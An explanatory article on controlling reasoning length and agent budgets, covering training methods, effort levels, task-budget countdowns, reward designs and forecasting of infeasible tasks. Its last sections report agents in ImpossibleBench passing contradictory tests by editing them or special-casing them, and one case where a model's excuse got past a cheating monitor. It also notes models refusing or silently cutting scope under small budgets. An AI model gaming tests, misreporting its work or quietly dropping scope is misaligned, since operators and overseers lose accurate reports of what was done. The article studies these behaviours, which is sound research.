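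The first stage of training uses hindsight labelling. Wen and colleagues took about 41,000 existing solutions and gave each a budget equal to its length, rounded up to the next multiple of 50. A solution of 1,230 tokens became an example of "Please answer within 1,250 tokens", with the markers in the right places. No solution exceeds its budget, so the number is always an upper limit in the training examples.

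In the second stage, the model solves problems itself and earns a reward:

reward = 0.7 × (1 if correct) + 0.15 × (1 if the format is right) + 0.15 × length score

length score = max(1 − γ × ((B − length) / B)², 0)

B is the budget, and γ is 1 for an answer within the budget and 16 for one that exceeds it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens (half the budget) has a length score of 0.75, the same as an answer of 2,250 tokens (an eighth over). At 2,500 tokens, the score is 0. But the length score makes up only 15% of the reward, so a correct answer that goes far over budget still earns a higher reward than a wrong one that fits.

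This stage began with a budget of 6,000 tokens, then moved to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and ended with a mixture of all four. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. "Within budget" means the model finished by itself within the limit. To measure accuracy, a program cut off the reasoning at the limit and asked for a final answer.

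| Budget | Within budget, after training at 6,000 | Within budget, after full training | Accuracy, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.0% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 | 67.8% | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 | 76.2% | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 97.2% | 87.4% |

At the tightest budget in the table, the fully trained model still exceeded the limit on one problem in five. Some of the improvement at other budgets came from shorter answers in general. Training on the smaller budgets also raised compliance at 6,000 tokens, although the model had already trained at that level. A model that wrote less at every setting would show the same improvement. However, Wen and colleagues report that BudgetThinker uses more of its budget than ThinkPrune, a method without markers that often stops early.

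Markers at each eighth of the budget gave better accuracy than no markers or markers at fixed intervals of 50 or 250 tokens. The gain depends on the problems, however. On the harder AIME 2024, BudgetThinker scored 16.3% with a budget of 2,000 tokens, compared with 14.8% for the original model, and both scored 28.9% with a budget of 10,000.

These compliance rates aren't directly comparable to L1's average error, because a model can have an average error near zero and still exceed the requested length about half the time.

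### Requests outside the training range

Neither paper shows that length control works beyond the lengths used in training. L1's length errors were all measured on requests for 512 to 3,600 tokens, within its training range of 100 to 4,000. An RMSE of 18% in that range is not evidence of similar accuracy at 20,000 tokens.

BudgetThinker's 97.2% at 10,000 tokens is weak evidence that the model can keep to budgets outside its training range. Reward training stopped at 6,000 tokens, but the first stage included solutions of up to 10,000, and a generous limit is easy to meet. The results for the model given reward training only at 6,000 are more informative about tight budgets. When asked for 2,000 tokens, that model finished in time on fewer than half the problems, even though its first stage included short budgets.

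It is safer to train on the range of lengths that users will need. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model with both of L1's rewards, but with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Training ran for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, then about 100 with the maximum-length reward.

### What a named effort level promises

Most users of commercial models now choose a level instead of a number. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists the levels low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. It describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The hard limit is still max_tokens. The effort setting affects the whole response, including calls to software tools. On Claude Fable 5.2, it barely changes the length of the visible reply, so a user who wants a shorter reply has to ask for one in the prompt.

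OpenAI makes a similarly loose promise. Its documentation describes effort as a parameter that "guides the model on how much to think", with lower levels favouring speed and fewer tokens. The available levels depend on the model and can range from none to max. Google's Gemini models also have effort levels. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the level of Gemini 3.8 Flash in a test of physical reasoning.

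The same level name can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models, even from one developer. Anthropic warns that the levels don't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5, and recommends testing them again. The default level also changed, from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Claude Opus 5.5.

Part of the reason is that developers build the setting in different ways. Hallie explains that Claude receives the level along with the prompt and has learned in training how to behave at each one. Sun and colleagues describe several other methods. Kimi K3's developers penalised the model for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained with a numerical effort value and a penalty for every token. Under this method, the level determines how much an extra token has to help to be worth writing,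 so it doesn't correspond to any particular length.

### What users get at each level

Independent tests mostly confirm that models use more reasoning tokens at higher levels. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested several models on words such as "here" and "that", whose meaning depends on context. The mean number of reasoning tokens never fell as the level rose. But the mean at the top level varied widely between models, from 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 at max to 7,611 for GPT-5.2 at extra high.

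Two effort levels can also produce the same amount of reasoning. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to answer moral dilemmas with a single letter. It did no visible reasoning on any of the 720 prompts at low effort or the 720 at medium. At the highest level, it reasoned on about a fifth of prompts.

A lower reasoning setting doesn't always cost less. Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 and compared costs on the tasks that each model solved at every reasoning level. GPT-5.6 Luna, working as an agent, cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning set to "none" as at low effort. Without reasoning, the agent made 21.5 calls to the model per task instead of 5.4, and each call reprocessed the growing history.

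On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the cost generally rose with each level above "low", even though low was enough. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest ratio for any model and benchmark was 42. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that adapts to difficulty. Hallie, who works at Anthropic, writes that higher effort generally won't inflate Claude's usage on simple tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the result for Claude Sonnet 5, unless the tasks it solved at every level were not simple in Hallie's sense.

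Even the default effort level needs checking. Anthropic's documentation states that setting effort to the default has exactly the same effect as leaving it out, and the default for Claude Sonnet 5 is high. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared calls that explicitly set effort to high with calls that left it out, using 30 AIME problems with five calls each. The calls with an explicit "high" cost about 1 cent more on average, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2 cents. The behaviour may have changed between Moon's test and the current documentation, or the gap may still be due to chance, since 30 problems is a small sample.

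Higher effort usually improved accuracy, but no developer can promise this for a single task. On the 2026 AIME, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 75.7% at low to 96.7% at extra high. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% without reasoning, 72.3% at low and 97.3% at extra high. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra high that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. Each task ran only once per level, and in a separate test with four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. They are therefore weak evidence that more reasoning does harm, but a user can still pay more and get a failure where the cheaper setting would have succeeded.

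Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest level and repeating the task at the highest only if the first answer fails a check. For every model and benchmark, this succeeded at least as often as always using the highest level. Counting the cost of repeated attempts, the median saving was 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Terminal-Bench, four of the eight models became cheaper to run and four more expensive. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which many users don't have.

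## Testing an agent that is given a budget

A model that writes one answer under a token limit only has to decide when to stop, while an agent makes many smaller decisions under the same limit. Suppose an office agent has 20 steps to find an overdue bill in a user's email, check the amount and pay it. After six steps it has found one likely bill. It can pay that bill now, or look for a later correction first. Looking takes one step if the mailbox is small and ten if it is large, and the agent can't tell which until it looks. Each step it uses on the search also leaves one fewer for retrying the payment if it fails.

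An agent also has less control over how much of its budget it uses, because some budgets count what tools return, and a tool may return three lines or a very long file. Running out can do more damage too. For example, an agent that stops halfway may have paid a bill without marking it as paid, so somebody pays it again.

A good forecast of the remaining work would make these decisions easier, and *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether agents can produce one partway through a task.

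### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's task budgets were still in beta in late November 2026. The operator sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and Anthropic's server inserts a countdown into the conversation as Claude works.

The countdown includes Claude's reasoning, its tool calls, the tool results and the text it writes. The documentation gives the example of a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens. After two requests to the model, about 88,200 tokens remain. For the third request, Claude reads a tool result of 1,200 tokens and writes a report of 6,000, which leaves about 81,000. The whole task has used 19,000 tokens of the budget. The operator's program resends the conversation with every request, so it has sent about 20,820 tokens of input in total, but the countdown includes each piece only once. The operator still pays for resent text, so a task budget does not limit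 the bill.

One budget covers everything Claude does in response to one user message. If the user writes "Continue.", a new budget starts, so the setting doesn't limit a whole conversation. For now, the new countdown also subtracts any earlier history still in the conversation, so it may start well below the stated total.

Only the model receives the countdown. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's page, the responses contain no field for the remaining budget, so the operator's program has to add up the output tokens and tool results. The program can send the server a remaining amount, which is useful after it has replaced old messages with a summary. But if it lowers that amount while still resending the full history, the server subtracts the same tokens twice, so the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes early. In a test, this request error would look like excessive caution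 by the model.

The budget is advisory, and Anthropic gives no compliance rate for it, so an operator who needs one has to test a range of budgets. Anthropic recommends first measuring usage without a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of that usage. About 99 tasks in 100 would fit within that budget anyway, so any large change in usage would come from simply giving the model a number. This is worth checking because a generous word cap made every model write more in the length tests described earlier. Lower budgets would then show whether usage follows the request, at least until they become too small for the task, when Claude may refuse it or stop early.

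The setting works on Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, among others, but not on Claude Sonnet 5 or in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

### What a countdown changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, compared agents that received a running count of their tool calls with agents that received none. Their main test used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web research. The agents could search the web and open pages, with a separate limit for each tool. A program ended the run when either limit ran out. These are the averages per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

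| Countdown | Limit per tool | Searches | Pages opened | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| No | 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
| No | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
| Yes | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |

Without a countdown, the agent made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100, and only 9% of its runs reached the limit of 30. The agent was never told the limit, so these results show how many searches it makes by default, not whether it follows a budget.

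With a countdown and a limit of 10, the agent was about as accurate as the uninformed agent with a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less. But compared with the uninformed agent under the same limit of 10, it cost 31% more, used more of its allowance, and opened nearly twice as many pages.

At a limit of 100, the countdown raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for all three models on all three sets of search questions. The effect was much larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, where Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash. With a limit of 50 tool calls, the agent solved 36.8% of tasks without the countdown and 55.4% with it. Both versions averaged about 46 calls, which is so close to the limit that it suggests many runs without the countdown ended with the repair unfinished, and that the agent with the countdown used its last calls to complete the work. With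 a limit of 70, the difference was smaller: the agent solved 63.0% of tasks without the countdown and 70.0% with it.

These figures measure success within the budget, not compliance with it, because a program stopped the agents at the limit. Some of the improvement may also come from advice that accompanied the countdown. In the search tests, the prompt recommended three to five varied queries at once while at least 70% of the budget remained, and a single focused query once less than 30% was left.

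Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system, BATS, which plans its research and checks each proposed answer against the remaining budget. With a limit of 100, it answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, almost twice as many as the plain agent. But it kept making new attempts until a budget ran out, using about 87 searches and $1.10 per question, about eleven times the cost of the plain agent with the same limit.

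### Agents that lose track of their spending

A countdown is less useful if the agent has to remember to check it. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2.6 million and 5.6 million items to process, such as search queries paired with products, where the agent had to judge whether each product was relevant to the query. The budget was 5 million tokens, with output tokens counted double and cached input tokens counted at a tenth. This was far too few to ask a language model about every item, so the agent had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model.

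The agent could check its remaining budget at any time. It was told to do so regularly and warned that the run would stop when the budget ran out. Ten models attempted three tasks twice each, for a total of 60 runs. The agent reached the token limit in 21 of them. It had already written the required output file in 13 of those runs, but not in the other eight. Four of those eight were among GPT-5.6 Sol's six runs.

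In one of its runs, a summary of the model's reasoning included the phrase "keeping an eye on the budget". The agent then started a script that labelled thousands of samples by calling the language model for each one, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. A single action like this can commit most of the budget, so a countdown that updates between actions may come too late. The agent could have run the script on ten samples first and used the result to estimate the cost of the rest.

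Staying within budget did not guarantee good work either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened one of the input files, received the first 49 lines and treated them as the whole file. It delivered 49 answers out of millions, but because it ended the run with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, the run would count as a success in a compliance rate.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had reached the limit, stating the same budget but no longer stopping the agent when it reached the limit. Claude Opus 5's average score for recognising AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.500 to 0.800. But in the product search task, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 and still scored about half of what it does when asked about each item directly. The limit had therefore lowered scores a lot in some runs, while in others the agent was following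 a poor plan that more tokens didn't fix. Each repeat was a fresh attempt, so luck may account for part of the change.

### Training with consequences for overspending

None of these agents had been trained specifically for their budgets. Lamb and colleagues tested whether such training helps, using the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. They ran most of their experiments in AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. Each budget limited steps (turns in which the agent submits code), API calls (requests from the code to an app) or tokens. Tool results didn't count toward the token budget, whereas they do in Anthropic's version. They also used BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it and has a budget of turns.

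Each combination of resource and model size had its own policy, which made eight experiments. Each policy was trained on six budgets. In AppWorld, these ranged from the 1st to the 90th percentile of what an agent trained only to solve tasks had used. For the 9B model, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. Besides the countdown after each turn, the agent received advice on saving the resource. Under a token budget, it also had to state how many tokens its next turn would use.

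With a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9B model solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks within budget and the 4B model solved 19%. These figures are probably low mainly because the models couldn't solve many of the tasks at all, rather than because they overspent. The budget was generous, since 29 steps were enough for 90% of the runs of the agent trained only to solve tasks. The compliance figures are better evidence of a budgeting problem. Across the whole range of token budgets, from 896 to 3,904, the untrained 9B model stayed within budget in fewer than half of its runs, despite the reminders. Training on task success alone raised the success rate, but compliance remained weak, and the agent spent about the same amount whatever budget it received.

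### Ten ways to pay for the same run

Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards. The table shows their formulas applied to a budget of 20 steps. The last column gives each method's distance from the best of the ten, in percentage points of within-budget success, averaged over all budgets and all eight experiments.

| Reward | Solved in 15 steps | Solved in 25 | Failed in 15 | Failed in 25 | Distance from best |
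|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 0.38 to 0.88 | 0 | −0.63 to −0.13 | 2.92 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.63 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.63 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.24 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.62 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 1 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 7.56 |
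| Linear-Mag | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.13 | 14.01 |

The run that solved the task in 25 steps scores 0 under Gate, the same as a failure within budget. Gate-Neg lowers that run's score to −1, so a failure within budget scores higher.

The training algorithm compares each run's reward with the average for eight runs on the same task and budget, and discourages runs that fall below it. Suppose two of the eight solve the task within budget, two solve it but overspend, and four fail within budget. Under Gate, the average reward is 0.25, and the overspending runs and the failures all fall 0.25 below it. Under Gate-Neg, the average is 0. The four failures match it, and only the overspending runs fall below it, by a full point.

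This has a price near the limit. Imagine an agent that can either give up now, within budget, or carry on with probability p of finishing in time and overspend otherwise. Giving up earns 0 under both rewards. Carrying on earns

Gate: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Gate-Neg: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Continuing is always worth trying under Gate, but under Gate-Neg it is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing within budget is above one half. An agent trained with Gate-Neg should therefore stop if that chance is 40%. Over ten such runs, stopping avoids going over budget six times on average and loses four successes. An agent can sometimes avoid this tradeoff by working until its last step and then stopping, but not if it can't predict how much of the budget the next turn will use, which is often the case when the budget is set in tokens.

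The results fit this account. Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance of all the rewards, but its within-budget success was 6.00 points behind the best method on average, compared with 3.33 for Gate. Lamb and colleagues also suspect that the harsh penalty makes the agent hesitate near the limit. But Gate-Neg had the highest success of all ten methods at 16.1% of the budgets, compared with 12.4% for Gate. If a program cuts the agent off at the limit anyway, Gate is probably the better choice. Gate-Neg suits an operator who has no such program, or for whom overspending does more harm than an unfinished task.

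Linear-Mag came last by a wide margin. It still gives a reward of 0.88 for the 25-step solution, and 0.5 even for a solution that takes twice the budget, so it gives the agent little incentive to finish within budget.

Trunc and Gate give the same rewards, but Trunc stops every training run at the limit, while Gate lets it continue and then gives no reward. Gate did better, perhaps because the training algorithm can discourage actions past the limit only if the training runs include some. Trunc takes less compute to train because it doesn't generate those extra steps.

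Rate and Dual keep a separate penalty for each budget and adjust it during training. They raise it when more than 5% of the runs at that budget go over, and lower it when fewer do. Dual adds a second penalty that grows with the size of the excess, up to 0.5. This matters most when all eight runs on a task exceed the budget. The first penalty then lowers all eight rewards equally, so it cancels out when the algorithm compares them with their average, but the second is still larger for a run of 35 steps than for one of 21.

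Small differences in the last column mean little, because most methods had only one training run per experiment. When Lamb and colleagues trained Linear-Mag three times on the same task, the results differed by around ten points at some budgets. For Sigmoid-Gate, the spread was a few points. The order of Dual, Gate and Linear-Cost could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The gap between Gate and Gate-Neg is somewhat more convincing, but it could also be partly due to chance.

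### How the agents saved, and where it carried over

An agent with a step budget can save steps by putting several API calls into one block of code. The agent trained only to solve tasks made about one call per step at every budget. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. In BabyAI, an agent with a budget of seven turns sent seven moves toward a door in a single turn and finished the task in four turns. Batching moves is risky because the agent receives no new observation between them, and one unrecognised move cancels the whole batch but still uses up the turn.

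The prompt recommended batching, and Lamb and colleagues didn't test the effect of this advice separately from the effect of the reward. The agent trained only to solve tasks was given the same advice but hardly followed it, so the advice alone can't explain the difference.

The agent generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, especially on hard tasks. The number of API calls depended strongly on task difficulty but changed little with the budget. Raising a limit on calls is therefore unlikely to make the agent use many more.

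The gains carried over to budgets not used in training. In AppWorld, these included step and call budgets above and below the training range, but the token budgets were all within it. The agents trained with the better rewards also kept their advantage in success and compliance on a harder set of 417 AppWorld tasks that included unfamiliar apps. The 9B model's success on these tasks kept rising as the budget increased beyond 29 steps, the highest used in training.

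The most demanding test used ASTRA, a collection of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and messages. The budgets ran from 2 to 14 steps, mostly tighter than anything in training. Without further training, the agents trained with the better rewards again generally did better than both the untrained models and those trained only to solve tasks, and Gate-Neg was again among the most compliant. Lamb and colleagues had adapted ASTRA so that the agents could use its unfamiliar tools through the same kind of Python code as in AppWorld, which probably made the transfer easier. It is unclear whether the training would carry over to an agent that acts differently, such as through the structured tool calls ASTRA normally uses.

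No reward produced perfect compliance at every budget, so a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Each policy also managed only one resource. An agent that has learned to save steps by making more calls per step could easily exceed a separate limit on calls.

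## Recognising requests that cannot be met

An agent that goes over its budget may have planned badly, or the budget may have been too small for anyone to finish the task. A compliance rate counts both runs as violations, although better planning would fix only one of them. The same doubt arises with every kind of request. A requested level can be out of reach for four reasons:

| Reason | Example with the delivery robot | How to check |
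|---|---|---|
| The environment forbids it | Every route crosses a busy square that costs at least 6, and the operator requests 4 | Calculate the lowest possible cost |
| The data contain no example | Careful driving could achieve 4, but the cheapest recorded round cost 9 | Look up the range of costs in the records |
| Two requests conflict | The robot can earn 80 points or keep the cost to 10, but can't do both in one round | Make each request on its own |
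| This model lacks the skill | Another policy achieves 4 on the same streets | Try a different model |

The environment's limit is usually the hardest to establish, because a better model might succeed even if every available one fails. Dima and colleagues can calculate the lowest and highest expected cost, but only when the designer knows how the environment responds. Otherwise, a tester can be sure mainly that self-contradictory requests cannot be met, such as a request for a 1,000-word report in at most 300 tokens.

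Since the model cannot avoid failing, how it fails is what matters. It may level off at the best it can reach, behave erratically, fall back on its usual behaviour or exceed the requested level. It may also refuse, do a smaller task without saying so, or falsely report success.

### Asking for more than the data contain

Nguyen and colleagues trained policies on D4RL data and then requested an expert's return, a score of 100. The environment allows this score, because an expert policy has earned it, but many of the datasets come from much weaker policies. These are the scores on medium-replay data, with and without a remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose:

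| Robot | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Hopper | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Walker | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |

On HalfCheetah, the simple network RvS scored slightly below 0, which is the score of a policy that acts at random. The same network scored 40.4 with the remedy, so the data contained much better behaviour. An operator who asks such a policy for too much can therefore get worse performance than a more modest request would have produced.

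The countdown probably makes this worse. RvS takes as input the remaining return divided by the remaining steps. Suppose the operator requests 10 points per step and the robot earns 4. Halfway through the episode the input has risen to 16 points per step, and after 90% of the episode it is 64. The input resembles the data less and less as the robot falls further behind.

The Decision Transformer levelled off instead, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the policy has reached its best level. It may have stopped using the request and gone back to the most common behaviour in the data. On Hopper, the Decision Transformer scored 56.4, while RvS scored 87.7 with the same data. Part of the remedy gives high-return episodes more weight in training, which makes good behaviour more common in the data, and the Decision Transformer's score then rose to 76.9. This fits the explanation that it had been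 defaulting to common behaviour, though its results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs. Similarly, the Qwen3 models used around 400 tokens of reasoning when asked for 256.

The extra weight alone didn't make RvS reliable, because its return still dropped quickly once the request passed the best recorded return. The other part of the remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

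loss = Σ (a − π(s, R))² + α Σ (a − π(s, R + ε))²

Here a is the recorded action, s the situation and R the return label. The second sum covers only the 5% of episodes with the highest returns. The random number ε is always large enough to raise the whole episode's label to at least the best return on record. If that best return is 40, an episode that earned 39 might also appear with a label of 55, and the network learns to take the same actions for both labels. When asked for an impossibly high return, it then takes roughly the actions recorded in the best episodes.

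Across nine datasets, the remedy raised the average score of RvS from 64.6 to 76.5 and that of the Decision Transformer from 66.7 to 71.9. It makes an excessive request harmless, but the policy still cannot meet it. The HalfCheetah policy delivers about 40 when asked for 100, and the operator cannot tell from its behaviour that 100 was unachievable. Doctor, which picks the action whose estimated value is nearest to the request, has the same drawback.

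### Asking for two things that conflict

A policy that is asked for both a return and a cost may be able to reach each one separately but not both together. The relabelled copies in the Constrained Decision Transformer's training data teach the policy to give up return in such cases rather than exceed the requested cost. Liu and colleagues count a pair as conflicting if the requested return is higher than that of any recorded episode with exactly the requested cost.

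The test of the copies raised the requested return while holding the requested cost fixed. With the copies, the achieved return rose and then levelled off, and the cost stayed under the limit. Without them, the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit. Adding the copies reduced reward only slightly, from an average score of 85 over the five tasks to 83.

The copies always put the requested cost ahead of the requested return, so an operator who would rather exceed the cost than miss the return cannot ask for that. The rule for finding conflicts also relies on the records, not the environment. If no recorded driver ever earned 80 points at a cost of 10, the copies train the policy to earn fewer points, even if a better driver could achieve both.

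Because the rule compares returns at exactly the same cost, it also finds some conflicts that don't exist. Suppose the best round with a cost of 10 earned 60 points, and a round with a cost of 8 earned 70. A request for 65 points at a cost of 10 counts as a conflict, although the second round earned more points at a lower cost. This does little harm, because the program copies the best round with a cost of 10 or less, which here is the 70-point round.

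### Budgets far too small for the task

Anthropic warns that when a task budget is clearly too small, Claude may decline the task, aggressively cut its scope, or stop early with a partial result. The documentation's example is 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours. Anthropic advises operators who see unexpected refusals or early stops to raise the budget before they look for other causes. The documentation doesn't specify how often each reaction occurs or how small a budget has to be to cause one.

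If the operator enters a budget below 20,000 tokens, the server returns an error and Claude never starts, so the failure is easy to recognise. But the server checks only whether the budget meets this fixed minimum, not whether it is enough for the task. It therefore accepts the budget in Anthropic's own example, which is far too small for the task.

An operator can easily notice a refusal but may not notice that an agent has done less than it was asked to do. Suppose an operator asks for a security audit of 200 files and the agent checks 30. If the agent reports this, the operator can pay for the rest. If it lists only the problems it found, the other 170 files appear safe. Both runs stay within budget, so they count the same in the compliance rate.

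When a model completes only part of a task, the budget wasn't necessarily too small. In tests by Sonthalia and colleagues, one agent delivered 49 answers out of millions with nearly all its tokens unused. A tester can check whether the budget was the cause by repeating the task with an ample one.

### Forecasting failure partway through a task

An agent often can't tell at the start whether its budget is large enough, but it learns more with every turn. *BAGEN* tests how well agents use this information. The procedure has three steps:

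1. The agent attempts the task with no budget, while a program records each turn and its cost.
2. The program replays the recording up to each turn, states how much the agent has used so far, and asks for a forecast. The agent gives a lower and an upper bound on the remaining cost, or answers "impossible".
3. The program compares the forecast with what the rest of the run cost and whether the run succeeded within a set limit.

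A forecast of how many more tokens a run will use scores well if its range is narrow and contains the true number. If the rest of the run took 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7, because it is 300 tokens wide. A range of 600 to 900 scores 0, because it doesn't contain 1,000.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it answers questions that require several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, it repairs software, with a limit of 160 turns. In Warehouse, it manages stock for 24 simulated weeks under limits on money, time and storage space. Warehouse has no natural pass mark, so the researchers asked about goals, half of which were reachable.

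In Sokoban, whether a request could be met depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56.2% of the puzzles and Qwen3 solved 7.0%, so Qwen3 usually could not meet a request that was reasonable for Claude Opus 4.7.

Even the best forecasts were poor. On successful runs, the best model's ranges contained the true cost 46.4% of the time in Sokoban (Claude Opus), 36.5% in Search-R1 (Claude Sonnet), 44.3% in SWE-bench (GPT-5.2) and 50.2% in Warehouse (Gemini). Models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at forecasting, with a correlation of about 0.35.

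In all 20 combinations of model and environment, ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. This held at every stage of the run. Weaker models gave more optimistic estimates than stronger ones. An agent that requests 10,000 more tokens is therefore likely to need more than that.

On runs that eventually failed, the models still forecast success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In Search-R1, three of the five models never correctly identified an impossible task. This result is based on little data. The paper gives 2,000 to 3,000 forecasts for each model and environment, but search runs were very short. Claude Opus, for example, averaged 1.78 turns over 128 runs, which leaves only about 100 forecasts.

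### Stopping when the agent answers "impossible"

The researchers then calculated what would happen if a program ended each run at the first "impossible":

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
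| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

These savings are larger than one would expect from models that recognise failure so late, probably because a single "impossible" answer triggers the rule. If a model forecasts success 70% of the time on a run that will fail, the other 30% of its answers are "impossible", and one of those may come early. The savings were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench, where runs are long, and close to zero in Search-R1.

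A single false alarm is also enough to end a run that would have succeeded. If GPT-5.2's false alarms were spread evenly over all forecasts, a successful run with 11 forecasts would have a 53% chance of at least one. The reported loss in overall success is much smaller, at 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so the false alarms must be concentrated in a few runs. They may be spread differently on an operator's own tasks, so the operator should count them per run. The forecasts also use tokens, which reduces the saving.

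When researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban forecasts, it improved much more at predicting success or failure than at giving accurate cost ranges. Its accuracy at predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it had imitated correct examples. The share of its ranges containing the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after further reinforcement learning.

The share of ranges containing the true cost can rise above 47%. It exceeded 90% when the training examples used ranges 1,000 tokens wide, but a range that wide gives little information in a task limited to 2,500 tokens. The same small model reached 56.7% in Search-R1 and 78.5% for money in Warehouse. Little of the skill carried over to other tasks. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score.

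Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage failed completely. In some cases the model answered "impossible" to everything, which is useless because it flags the runs that would succeed along with those that would fail.

### Reporting success anyway

Optimistic forecasts waste tokens, but the operator at least finds out that the task failed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether agents would hide the failure. It changed the automated tests for programming tasks so that no program could both follow the written specification and pass. If a function should return 4, the changed test might require 5, or require both 4 and 5 for the same input.

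The prompt told the agents to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the specification, and not to modify the tests. Any run that passed had therefore broken the instructions, and Zhong and colleagues call the share of such runs the cheating rate. On 349 software repairs with contradictory tests, the rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. When a single expected result was wrong, GPT-5's rate was 76%, but it was 2.9% on shorter, self-contained problems with the same kind of error.

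Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or code that counted the test's calls and changed its answer on the second one. One GPT-5 solution created a value that counted as equal to any text. In every case the operator sees a passed test, whether or not the agent says it succeeded.

Reading the agent's explanation doesn't always reveal the problem. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated database settings but kept giving them priority, as the changed test required. It called this backward compatibility, and a second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. On the software repairs, such monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cheating runs.

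A stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on the shorter problems than on the software repairs. When the shorter problems had contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the software repairs, a similar change lowered the rate from 66% to 54%.

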